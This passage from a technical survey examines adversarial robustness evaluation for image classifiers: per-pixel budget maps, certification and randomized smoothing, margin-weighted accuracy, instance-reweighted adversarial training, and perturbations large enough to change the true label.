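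| Training, average size 0.3 | Attack 0.1 | Attack 0.3 | Attack 0.5 | Attack 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92.6% | 89.1% | 30.5% | 20.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.2% | 91.0% | 61.8% | 46.3% |
| Combined | 93.0% | 89.2% | 47.9% | 31.5% |

At an attack size of 0.5, the extra cap removes almost half of the Mahalanobis version's lead. Longer perturbations in training could explain the lost part of the lead, although the cap also makes the training attack weaker on average. The training budget alone doesn't seem to explain the steep fall between 0.3 and 0.5, because the classifier trained uniformly at 0.1 falls over the same range, from 83.9% to 16.6%. A classifier trained at 0.5 still catches 86.5% of attacks at 0.7.

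The training attack also has a weakness in how it keeps to its limit. When a perturbation is too long, Erdemir and colleagues shorten it without changing its direction. They call this a projection, but it is a rescaling. Shortening gives the nearest allowed point for an ordinary ℓ2 ball, but the nearest point of an ellipsoid usually lies in another direction. Suppose there are two features, the limit is δ₁² + (δ₂/4)² ≤ 1, and the loss rises by δ₁ + δ₂. Each gradient step moves both features equally, and rescaling preserves that direction, so the attack ends at about (0.97, 0.97) and raises the loss by 1.94. The best allowed perturbation, about (0.24, 3.88), raises it by 4.12. Rescaling keeps the perturbation within the limit, but here it achieves less than half the possible increase in loss and makes almost no use of the second feature's larger budget. Clipping each pixel to a budget map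 avoids this problem.

### How much room each pixel has

For images, the best evidence of unequal tolerance comes from certification, which proves that a network's answer cannot change within a region. Liu and colleagues looked for the largest certifiable box around an image, with a separate half-width for every pixel. Their method passes a candidate box through the network layer by layer and computes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. It then adjusts the half-widths by gradient steps to maximise the sum of their logarithms, and therefore the box's volume. If the resulting box can't be certified, the method shrinks it by 1% at a time until it can.

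The following half-widths are for one MNIST digit and two networks with three hidden layers. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the half-widths and the training budget of 0.1 would be half as large on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Uniform box | Uneven box (geometric mean) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0402 | 0.0450 | 1.12 |
| Adversarial training at 0.1 | 0.0568 | 0.1462 | 2.57 |

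Adversarial training makes the uniform box only 41% wider, but it more than triples the average width of the uneven one.

For a linear classifier, the ratio measures how unequally the pixels matter. If the margin is m and pixel j has weight w_j and budget b_j, a box is safe as long as Σ b_j|w_j| stays below m. The box's volume is largest when every pixel uses an equal share of the margin, so that b_j = m/(d|w_j|) for d pixels. The geometric mean of these budgets, divided by the uniform budget m/Σ|w_j|, equals the arithmetic mean of the |w_j| divided by their geometric mean. This ratio is 1 if all pixels matter equally and grows as they become more unequal. If half the pixels had one weight and half another, a ratio of 1.12 would mean that one half mattered about 2.6 times as much as the other, and a ratio of 2.57 would mean about 24 times as much.

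The uniform box therefore understates how far most pixels can move. It can grow only until the combined changes use up the margin, and the sensitive pixels use up most of it. In the adversarially trained network, some pixels have a certified half-width as large as 0.4, four times the training budget, and the proof allows all the other pixels to move within their own limits at the same time. So a map can go far above the training budget on some pixels without changing the answer, provided it stays low on the sensitive ones, where an attacker would concentrate the changes.

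The same pattern appears in averages over whole test sets, though its size varies. For the network in the table, the ratio rises from 1.13 with ordinary training to 2.77 with adversarial training. It rises from 1.05 to 1.47 on Fashion-MNIST, and from 3.27 to 5.20 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Some of the extra budget on MNIST is probably in the border pixels, which are black in nearly every digit and carry no information about the class. The method may also affect the ratio, because it certifies only part of the true safe region and, as Liu and colleagues note, its bounds loosen as ε grows.

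In a network adversarially trained to distinguish only 1 from 7, the pixels with the least room for perturbation are where the horizontal stroke of the 7 would be. The pixels of the vertical stroke, which both digits share, have plenty of room. Without adversarial training, the pattern is mostly noise.

An attacker who wants to use such a pattern needs to know whether it is the same for every image. Liu and colleagues compared the lists of half-widths for pairs of MNIST images and found an average cosine similarity of 0.977 for the ordinary network and 0.996 for the adversarially trained one, where 1 means identical shapes. They concluded that some pixels are consistently more robust than others. But by their own estimate, two lists of random numbers would score about 0.75. Li and colleagues object that large entries dominate cosine similarity, while the pixels that matter have small ones.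 They instead used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much must move to turn one pattern into the other. For a convolutional MNIST network, the average distance between images rose from 0.034 to 0.057 with adversarial training, compared with 0.045 between digits of different classes. It fell for fully connected MNIST networks. Convolutional networks are the usual choice for photographs, so a single map that is dangerous for every photograph is less likely than the results of Liu and colleagues suggest.

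Li and colleagues also give each pixel separate limits for rising and falling. Suppose a one-pixel classifier changes its prediction at 0.5 and the pixel is at 0.3. The pixel can rise by only 0.2 but can fall to 0 without changing the prediction. Symmetric limits would let it fall only to 0.1.

### Budgets set by local contrast

Attackers have their own reason to use uneven budgets, which is that people notice a change more easily in a clear sky than in grass. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) builds a budget map from this idea. For each colour value, the attack computes the standard deviation of that value and its two immediate neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically. It then allows larger changes where the picture varies more. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, gives the rule as x′ = (1 ± κσ)x, where σ is the local variation and κ sets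 the scale. As a budget map, this is

b_j = κ · σ_j · x_j

so the budget grows with the brightness of the pixel as well as with the local contrast.

A pixel on a straight vertical edge might have the value 0.5, with 0.2 to its left and 0.8 to its right. The horizontal standard deviation is 0.24. The pixels above and below it are also 0.5, so the vertical standard deviation is zero and the rule leaves the pixel unchanged. The rule is designed this way because a single altered pixel on a clean edge is easy to see. The attack also changes as few pixels as possible.

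Contrast maps concentrate the budget on texture and on slanted or curved outlines. A classifier may rely heavily on those areas, and the map would then do more damage than its average budget suggests, but the rule for building the map doesn't use any information about the network. The bracketing rule doesn't help to determine this either, because flat areas have a budget of zero, which makes its upper limit equal to clean accuracy.

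### Guarantees from unequal noise

Liu and colleagues' method gives looser bounds on deep networks. Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size. It classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the same answer on a share p > ½ of the copies, then no perturbation of ℓ2 size below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ used in the linear model.

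With a separate noise level σ_j for each pixel, dividing every pixel by its σ_j turns the problem back into the equal-noise case, and the guarantee becomes

√( Σ (δ_j/σ_j)² ) < Φ⁻¹(p)

Pixels with more noise get a larger guaranteed range. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that the theory is more complicated and that somebody has to choose a noise level for every pixel. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) writes the noise variances as λ²σ_j², which separates scale from shape in the same way as budget maps. It argues that a good shape enlarges the guaranteed region by widening the gap between the probabilities of the top two classes. The shape has to be the same for the original picture and the perturbed one. If a program computes the shape from the picture, the attacker can change it, and the formula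 above is no longer enough to prove the guarantee.

These guarantees are small when expressed as ℓ∞ budgets. Suppose p is 84.1%, so that Φ⁻¹(p) = 1, and σ is 0.25 for all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture. A box fits inside the guaranteed region only if its budget is below 0.25/√3072, or about 1.2/255. If p stayed the same, raising σ to 0.5 on half the values and lowering it to 0.125 on the other half would give budgets of about 2.3/255 and 0.6/255 respectively, both well below a training budget of 8/255.

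On the spam data, Erdemir and colleagues certified 50.96% of samples for the uniformly trained classifier with equal noise, and 66.45% with noise that followed the covariance of legitimate accounts. The gain was much larger with a different certificate, based on linear programming, which rose from 34.72% to 80.2% with ε set to 0.3 in both cases. But using the same ε does not make the regions equally large. Their formula for budgets based on correlation produces weights of at most 1, so at equal ε the shaped region would contain the whole uniform one and should be harder to certify. Yet the reported success rate for these budgets is 76.8%, more than twice the uniform figure. The regions probably differed in size, and without knowing by how much, one can't attribute the gain to their shape.

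### Uneven budgets on photographs

The closest experiment on photographs varies the budget in training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, divided CIFAR-10 pictures into four quadrants and trained two 18-layer networks with a budget of 6/255 in one quadrant and 12/255 in the other three. With the low budget at the bottom right, clean accuracy was 76.77% and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.75%. With the low budget at the top left, they were 78.00% and 47.69%. Every measure in the four-pixel example would give the two layouts the same value, because they contain the same budgets in different positions. But they trained only one network per layout, and ordinary variation between training runs could produce part of a difference of about one point.

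Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this result. It uses class activation maps, which highlight the regions that contribute most to a network's prediction, and lowers the budget by 1/255 everywhere else. They report noticeably better clean accuracy with little or no loss of robustness. Because no pixel's budget exceeds the original one, these results don't show how robust a network is when some pixels change by more than that.

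None of these studies tests an adversarially trained image classifier against an uneven budget map that exceeds its training budget, and no such test has turned up elsewhere. Research on patch attacks, which repaint a small area of the picture, and sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount, may come closer, because both give some pixels an unlimited budget and the rest none.

The test would not be difficult. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, an evaluator could allow 16/255 on half of the pixels and 8/255 on the rest. The larger budgets could go on the pixels with the largest gradients, on those with the smallest, or on a random half. All three budget maps have the same maximum, mean, ℓ2 size and volume, so any difference in accuracy would come only from position. For the PGD-trained network of Teymourian and colleagues, the bracketing rule implies that all three accuracies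 would fall between roughly 20% and 51%.

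## Attacks that concentrate on the weakest images

Zeng and colleagues allow the attack the same pixel budget on every image but give more weight in the final score to images on which the network is weak.

### Margins, weights and weighted accuracy

They judge how weak a network is on an image by its probability margin after the attack:

margin = p(correct class) − largest p(any wrong class)

If the network gives a perturbed cat a 50% probability of being a cat and 30% of being a dog, its closest rival, the margin is 0.2. Margins run from −1 to 1 and are negative when the network is wrong. Each image then gets the weight

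s = exp(−α · margin)

At α = 0, all images count equally. At α = 1, an image with a margin of −1 counts about 7 times as much as one with a margin of 1, and at α = 2, about 55 times as much.

Zeng and colleagues compare three accuracies. A_rob is ordinary robust accuracy. A_sa uses the same perturbed images but weights them:

A_sa = (sum of s over correctly classified images) / (sum of s over all images)

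This is the chance that the network correctly classifies an image the attacker picks at random, where each image's probability of being picked is proportional to its weight. A_tr uses the same weighting, but PGD maximises the weight times the loss instead of the loss alone.

The formula in the 2020 preprint also divides by the number of test images, although the normalised weights already sum to one. As written, it would give a perfect network a score of 0.01% on 10,000 images. Zeng and colleagues' 2021 conference version drops the extra division and reports the same results.

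Suppose a network classifies half of the perturbed images correctly with a margin of 0.4 and the other half wrongly with a margin of −0.4. Its ordinary robust accuracy is 50%. A_sa is lower for the same images and answers because it gives the misclassified images more weight. At α = 1 the weights are 0.67 and 1.49, so A_sa is 0.67/(0.67 + 1.49), or 31.0%. At α = 2 the weights are 0.45 and 2.23, and A_sa is 16.8%.

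### Results on CIFAR-10

Zeng and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), using either PGD training or TRADES, and attacked them with 20 PGD steps. In their preprint, they vary the test budget and α together.

| Training | Test budget | A_rob | A_sa, α = 1 | A_sa, α = 1.5 | A_sa, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0078 | 74.65% | 53.67% | 42.66% | 32.55% |
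| PGD | 0.016 | 66.30% | 43.70% | 33.14% | 24.19% |
| PGD | 0.031 | 49.29% | 25.09% | 17.33% | 11.66% |
| TRADES | 0.0078 | 76.89% | 61.69% | 53.37% | 45.08% |
| TRADES | 0.016 | 69.62% | 52.19% | 43.65% | 35.66% |
| TRADES | 0.031 | 53.38% | 33.36% | 25.92% | 19.78% |

At a quarter of its training budget and α = 2, the PGD-trained network scores 32.55%, below its unweighted accuracy at the full budget. A reader who saw only the percentages could easily mistake the effect of the weighting for that of a much larger perturbation.

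None of the test budgets exceeds the training budget, and the same is true of the conference version. That version omits the grid and tests CIFAR-10 only at 0.031, and it tests MNIST and Tiny ImageNet only at their training budgets of 0.3 and 0.016. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about a network facing a selective attacker who uses perturbations larger than the training budget.

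A rough estimate is possible, because the weighting changes the odds of a correct answer by a single factor:

A_sa / (1 − A_sa) = (1/k) · A_rob / (1 − A_rob)

Here k is the average weight of the misclassified images divided by the average weight of the correctly classified ones. At α = 1, the values in the table give a k of 2.5 to 2.9 for PGD training and 2.1 to 2.3 for TRADES, and k is highest at the largest budget for both. If k were 3 at 17/255, the 16.96% accuracy that Teymourian and colleagues measured for their PGD-trained network would fall to about 6%. This is only a guess, because it applies a factor from one network to another and extends it to twice the budget.

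### How a network can raise its weighted score

Because A_sa depends on k as well as on A_rob, it can rise without the network getting any more images right. In the example above, halving every margin, to 0.2 and −0.2, raises A_sa at α = 1 from 31.0% to 40.1%. A developer can shrink the margins without changing any of the network's answers by dividing all of its class scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities.

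A_sa also rises if the correctly classified images come closer to failing. If their margin drops from 0.4 to 0.1 while the other half of the images stays at −0.4, A_sa at α = 1 rises from 31.0% to 37.8%, because the correctly classified images carry more weight and still count as correct. A_sa is therefore a misleading guide to accuracy beyond the training budget. Images that barely survive at 8/255 are likely to be the first to fail at 9/255, so a network that would lose much of its accuracy under a slightly larger attack can score higher than one whose surviving images have large margins.

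For the same reason, a stronger attack can raise A_sa, so a measured A_sa, unlike measured robust accuracy, is not an upper bound. When Zeng and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100, A_rob fell by 1.6 to 2.8 points in all nine CIFAR-10 networks they tested, but A_sa rose or fell by at most 0.12 points. Smaller margins on the surviving images could have offset the effect of the newly broken ones, but it would be surprising for the two effects to cancel so closely in all nine networks, and the two measures may have come from runs with different attack settings.

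### Training with the same weights

As a defence, Zeng and colleagues use the weights in adversarial training. They multiply each perturbed image's loss by exp(−α_train · margin), so training concentrates on images that the network gets wrong or only narrowly gets right. The limit on the perturbation is the same for every image, unlike in methods that give each image its own training budget.

On CIFAR-10 the method appears to work. Training with α_train = 2 raised the weighted score of TRADES from 33.36% to 36.36% at α = 1, and from 19.78% to 23.62% at α = 2. On MNIST the weighted score at α = 2 rose more, from 52.15% to 66.71%, even though the attack broke slightly more images than before (ordinary robust accuracy fell from 95.59% to 95.20%). The score rose because the misclassified images lost weight relative to the others. On average, they weighed about 20 times as much as the correctly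 classified images with ordinary TRADES, and about 10 times as much after weighted training.

On CIFAR-10, TRADES networks trained with α_train = 0.1 and α_train = 2 both have an A_rob of 54.10%, but their A_sa is 34.03% and 36.36%, respectively. Both get the same number of images right, so the difference in A_sa comes entirely from the margins.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked these networks with PGD on a margin loss. They don't define the loss, but a margin loss normally measures how far the strongest wrong class is ahead of the correct one. The table shows results for the TRADES networks at a test budget of 0.031 and α = 1, with 20 steps for both attacks.

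| α_train | A_rob, ordinary PGD | A_sa, ordinary PGD | A_rob, margin-loss PGD | A_sa, margin-loss PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.38% | 33.36% | 49.50% | 25.64% |
| 0.1 | 54.10% | 34.03% | 50.34% | 26.14% |
| 1.0 | 54.05% | 34.90% | 49.66% | 25.59% |
| 1.5 | 53.91% | 35.62% | 48.98% | 25.49% |
| 2.0 | 54.10% | 36.36% | 48.95% | 25.70% |

With α_train = 2, the 3-point gain in A_sa shrinks to 0.06 points under the margin-loss attack, and unweighted accuracy falls by 0.55 points. The lightest weighting does best under this attack, but by less than a point, and Zeng and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs. More of the gain remains with PGD training, where A_sa rises from 25.09% to 26.49% under ordinary PGD and from 17.62% to 18.53% under margin-loss PGD. That network's weighting was also light, since the appendix lists its figures under α_train = 0.1, although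 the main results label it α_train = 2.

The gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy loss suggests why the attacks disagree. If z_j is the network's score for class j and y is the correct class, then

∇L = sum over wrong classes j of p_j · ∇(z_j − z_y)

Ordinary PGD therefore pushes towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to its probability. If one wrong class has nearly all of the remaining probability, the attack pushes almost only towards that class. If the probability is spread over nine wrong classes, the directions can partly cancel and weaken the attack, while a margin loss still pushes towards the most probable wrong class. A training method that flattens the probabilities can thus make ordinary PGD less effective without making images any harder to break. The results fit this explanation, since the gap in A_rob between the two attacks grows from 3.9 points without weighting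 to 5.2 points with α_train = 2.

The same formula helps to interpret A_tr, which Zeng and colleagues present as the accuracy against their strongest attacker. They describe this attacker as spending more energy on vulnerable images, but PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so multiplying an image's loss by a constant doesn't change the attack. The weight matters only because it changes with the margin during the attack, which adds a term that pushes the margin down. At α = 1, the weighting lowers the accuracy of ordinary TRADES from 33.36% (A_sa) to 31.10% (A_tr). Unweighted margin-loss PGD lowers it to 25.64%.

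### Other reweighting methods and stronger attacks

Other researchers have run into the same problem. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, starts from the claim that even very large networks lack the capacity to fit all adversarial images equally well, so training should concentrate on images near a decision boundary. It counts the PGD steps κ that an attack needs to make the network misclassify the image, out of a maximum of K, and assigns the weight

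w = ½ · [1 + tanh(λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K))]

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues, 2023) gives K = 10 and λ = −1 as the settings for GAIRAT. With these settings, the weight is almost exactly 1 for an image that the network already misclassifies, 0.12 for one that fails after five steps and 0.000006 for one that survives all ten. These weights differ far more than the exponential weights at α = 2, whose ratio is at most 55 to 1, and training practically ignores the images that the network already handles well.

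Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, tested a wide CIFAR-10 network trained with this method (GAIRAT). Its accuracy was 53.76% under a standard 20-step PGD attack at 0.031, compared with 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training. They then multiplied the network's scores by ten before computing the attack's loss, which does not change the network's predictions. GAIRAT's accuracy dropped to 43.89%, and to 43.27% under a longer attack with restarts. The same change weakened the attack on the ordinary network, whose accuracy rose to 52.61%. GAIRAT was thus seven points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training under the standard attack, but about three points less accurate when each network was tested under its most damaging attack.

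Hitaj and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking caused by the reweighted loss. The gradient formula above suggests that multiplying the scores by ten gets around the masking by concentrating the wrong-class probability on the strongest rival, so that ordinary PGD pushes in nearly the same direction as margin-loss PGD. In a network that is already confident, scaling instead brings the correct class's probability so close to 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. Adding steps would not have exposed the masking, because 200 small PGD steps hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

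Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, attribute the problem to the step count itself, which takes only a few values and depends on the path of the attack. In one example, PGD failed to break an image in 50 steps, while a version with momentum and adaptive step sizes broke it after about 15. Their method, MAIL, uses the same probability margin as Zeng and colleagues, but its weight levels off for very low margins instead of growing exponentially. The table gives their averages over five training runs of an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. CW is an attack based on a margin loss.

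| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| MAIL with adversarial training | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% |

Replacing the step count with a margin recovers most of the accuracy GAIRAT lost under AutoAttack, so the choice of measure matters. But it can't be the only problem, because MAIL with adversarial training still gains more than six points under PGD and loses 0.7 points under AutoAttack. This suggests that reweighting the loss also makes PGD a less reliable test.

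MAIL with TRADES is the only case in the table where reweighting clearly improves accuracy under AutoAttack. It raises that accuracy by 2.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points. It reweights only the penalty on differences between clean and perturbed predictions. The loss on clean images still counts every image equally, which may keep the network accurate on the easy ones. On a wider network, the gain under AutoAttack shrinks to 0.5 points, only slightly more than the variation between runs, and clean accuracy falls by 2.4 points.

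Later papers repeat the criticism. *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes most margin-based weights as heuristics and points out that the wrong class with the smallest margin isn't always the one the attack reaches. Fakorede and colleagues found that GAIRAT and MAIL gain robustness against PGD but lose it against stronger attacks. They propose a weight based on the network's confidence on the clean image and on how much its prediction changes under attack. They report consistent improvements against strong attacks too. All of these methods aim to raise ordinary robust accuracy, not A_sa.

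### Would a real attacker choose images this way?

Zeng and colleagues argue that uniform attacks are unrealistic because an attacker with full access to the network can compute every margin and choose images accordingly. But such an attacker can also see which perturbed images fool the network, and has no reason to submit any others. For any network that makes at least one error, accuracy would then be zero, which is also the limit of A_sa as α grows. At α = 1 or 2, the attacker would still submit many images that it knows don't fool the network. Zeng and colleagues treat α as a measure of the attacker's power, but don't derive its value from anything an attacker does.

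Many of the heavily weighted images are also misclassified without any attack. The PGD-trained network has a clean accuracy of 82.00%, so these images account for 18 of its 50.7 points of error at 0.031. For the same reason, A_sa can be low even without an attack. If a network classifies 90% of clean images correctly with a margin of 0.8 and the rest wrongly with a margin of −0.5, its weighted clean accuracy at α = 2 is only 40%.

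A theorem by Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, supports the view that weighting mostly restates errors already counted. They consider an adversary who may reweight the data within a fixed distance of the original distribution to make the error rate as high as possible. As long as the adversary can't push the error all the way to 100%, the reweighted error ranks classifiers in exactly the same order as the ordinary error. The adversary can only move weight from correct examples to wrong ones, so the outcome depends only on how many of each there are. For the distance that Zeng and colleagues use in an additional test, with the adversary's limit written as ρ, the lowest accuracy works out as

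A_worst = A − √(2ρ · A · (1 − A))

and zero where this would be negative. With ρ = 0.1, the 53.38% of TRADES becomes 31.1% and the 49.29% of PGD training becomes 26.9%. These figures look much worse than the originals but contain no new information about the networks.

The theorem does not cover A_sa, because A_sa's weights depend on the margins and it can distinguish between two networks with equal robust accuracy. It adds information about confidence, which is not the same as resistance to attack.

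Selecting images does matter when the attacker knows something about them in advance, such as their class, but can't test each one. Fakorede and colleagues cite measurements by Xu and colleagues in which an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 17% on cats and 59% on ships. Someone who can choose what to photograph but has no access to the network could exploit this difference by choosing cats. An evaluator can measure the risk by reporting robust accuracy for each class, without choosing a value of α.

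## When a larger perturbation changes the correct answer

Robust accuracy counts a prediction as correct only if it matches the original label. If a perturbation is large enough to make a picture of a horse look like a dog, "horse" still counts as correct and "dog" as an error, even though "dog" is now the right answer.

### Budgets that erase the picture

At a uniform ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, so robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common class. The ceiling of 10% given in the first section assumed ten equally common classes. If 70% of the test images belonged to one class, the ceiling would be 70%. If pixels must take whole levels from 0 to 255, the attacker needs a budget of 128 levels, because with 127 a black pixel can rise only to 127 and a white one can fall only to 128. Low-contrast pictures require a smaller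 budget. For example, the attacker can turn a picture whose values all lie between 0.3 and 0.7 grey with a budget of 0.2.

Under a budget map, the same limit applies pixel by pixel. The attacker can erase any pixel with b_j ≥ 0.5 by setting it to grey, so accuracy can't exceed the maximum achievable from the remaining pixels. Erasing the border of an MNIST image barely lowers this maximum. But suppose a 1 and a 7 share the same vertical stroke and differ only in the 20 pixels of the horizontal one. A map with 0.5 on those 20 pixels and 0 on the other 764 has a mean budget of only about 3/255, but it lets the attacker make the two digits identical.

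This assumes the same map for every picture. If the map follows the outline of each object, greying out the object leaves a silhouette that may still reveal the class.

### The lowest error any classifier can reach

An attacker can also make two pictures identical without turning them grey, by moving both to the point halfway between them. This works if

|x_j − x′_j| ≤ 2b_j for every pixel j

or, with a uniform budget, if their ℓ∞ distance is at most 2ε.

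Bhagoji and colleagues use such pairs to calculate their lower limit on the error of any classifier. They take k pictures from each of two classes and look for the largest number M of mergeable pairs in which no picture appears twice. Each pair costs every classifier at least one error, so

lowest error = M / 2k

With 2,000 pictures per class and 400 such pairs, the lowest error would be 10%. No picture may appear in more than one pair, because a cat that resembles 50 horses adds only one error. The classifier can misclassify the cat and classify all the horses correctly. Bhagoji and colleagues use optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another, to prove that some classifier reaches this minimum. Pydi and Jog (2019) give a simpler proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*. Bhagoji and colleagues' theorem allows very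 general sets of perturbations, so an evaluator could also calculate the limit for a budget map.

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest possible error for classes 3 and 7 in each dataset: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞, this error was almost always zero on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for budgets below 0.5. At 0.5, every image can be turned the same grey, so the best accuracy on two classes drops to 50%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest error rose above zero only after 0.2, or 51/255. Images of different classes that can be perturbed into the same picture therefore explain practically none of the errors on these pairs at the usual budgets. On CIFAR-10, this holds up to about six times the usual 8/255.

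Adversarial training still worked for these pairs at perturbation sizes of 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. This suggests that the ten-class MNIST network's sudden drop in accuracy past 0.3 came more from its training than from lost information, though telling a 3 from a 7 is easier than recognising ten digits.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between any two training images with different labels, after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images. An attacker with a budget below half that distance can't turn any two of these differently labeled images into the same image.

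| Dataset | Smallest distance | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 94/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 27/255 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a few broad classes) | 0.180 | 23/255 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 12/255 |

At a test budget of 16/255, an attacker could make at least one pair of SVHN images with different labels identical, but no such pair in the other three datasets. Each dataset's limit depends only on its closest pair, so a budget above the limit may force a classifier to misclassify only one image.

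The smallest distance also depends on how many images are compared. Risse and colleagues used 10,000 images per dataset and found 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10, both larger than the distances in the full training sets. With more images than those sets contain, the smallest distance would probably shrink further. So even if the lowest error is zero on a sample, it may be higher across all the images the network could be given. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that very close pairs must be rare, since the test images they checked were also well separated from training images of other classes.

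### Why separated classes don't make a robust model learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that if images with different labels are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect robust accuracy at a budget of r. This classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest original image. An attack of size r leaves an image within r of its own class and at least r from every other class, so its original class is still the nearest, or at worst tied.

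The proof uses the distance to every possible image of a class, including those in the test set, but a developer has only the training images. With those alone, the rule becomes the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, which reached only 78.85% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024). A test image may be far from every other class but even further from the training images of its own class.

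A neural network can also learn to resist an attack on nearly all its training images but fail on many new ones. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network at 0.031, less than a third of the budget at which the first training images could merge. Under a ten-step PGD attack at that budget, it classified 93.45% of the training images correctly but only 43.51% of the test images. For TRADES, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under attack from 42.65 to 26.49 points and raised robust test accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%.

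Tasks with the same distance between classes can still differ in difficulty. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares three versions of MNIST that have the same distance between classes. The robustness score, which the paper calls resilience, was 91.3% for smoothed digits, 94.6% for rescaled originals and 98.6% for rescaled digits made of only two pixel values.

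Class separation is also a poor guide to the training budget. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) studies random corruptions instead of attacks. Its best overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a training budget less than a fifth of the separation value, while the best budget on a simple two-dimensional dataset was about twice the separation value.

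### Perturbations that also mislead people

The limits so far account for a change in the correct label only when the attacker can turn the image into one from another class in the dataset. A perturbed image of a horse can look like a dog without matching any dog image in the dataset, and this can happen at much smaller budgets.

Tsipras and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2018, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They ran PGD with large budgets against ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The images made against ordinary networks looked like noisy versions of the originals, whereas those made against adversarially trained networks often looked like another class. This may be because adversarial training removes the weak features, as it does in the linear model, so the attacker has to change the strong ones, which people are more likely to notice.

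| Dataset and norm | Training budget | Large test budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 0.125 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet, ℓ2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |

Tsipras and colleagues write that perturbations of these sizes could change the correct class, which would make training against them impossible. They illustrate this with example images but report no human error rate. The claim about training can't apply to MNIST under ℓ∞, because they trained with the large budget there.

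*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people are misled at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The paper's best network had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack, which left 2,629 of the 10,000 test images misclassified. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the perturbed versions of these images and rated their confidence as low or high. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, and the rest showed no clear object.

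The people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 images on average. Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy at 90.46%, assuming that people would also have recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right. Some of the remaining 9.5 points of error are not due to the attack, because the same people also misread some of the clean versions. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the perturbed images than on the clean ones. If that means percentage points, they misread about 11% of the clean versions, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points.

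The attack was designed to fool the network, so the 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness either. An attack aimed at people might mislead them more often. Attacks on more robust networks tend to produce more convincing changes, so the share of altered labels depends on the network as well as the budget. The study is also small, and its raters were familiar with the project.

Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar ceiling by a different route. They trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the adversarial loss with the formula

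L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

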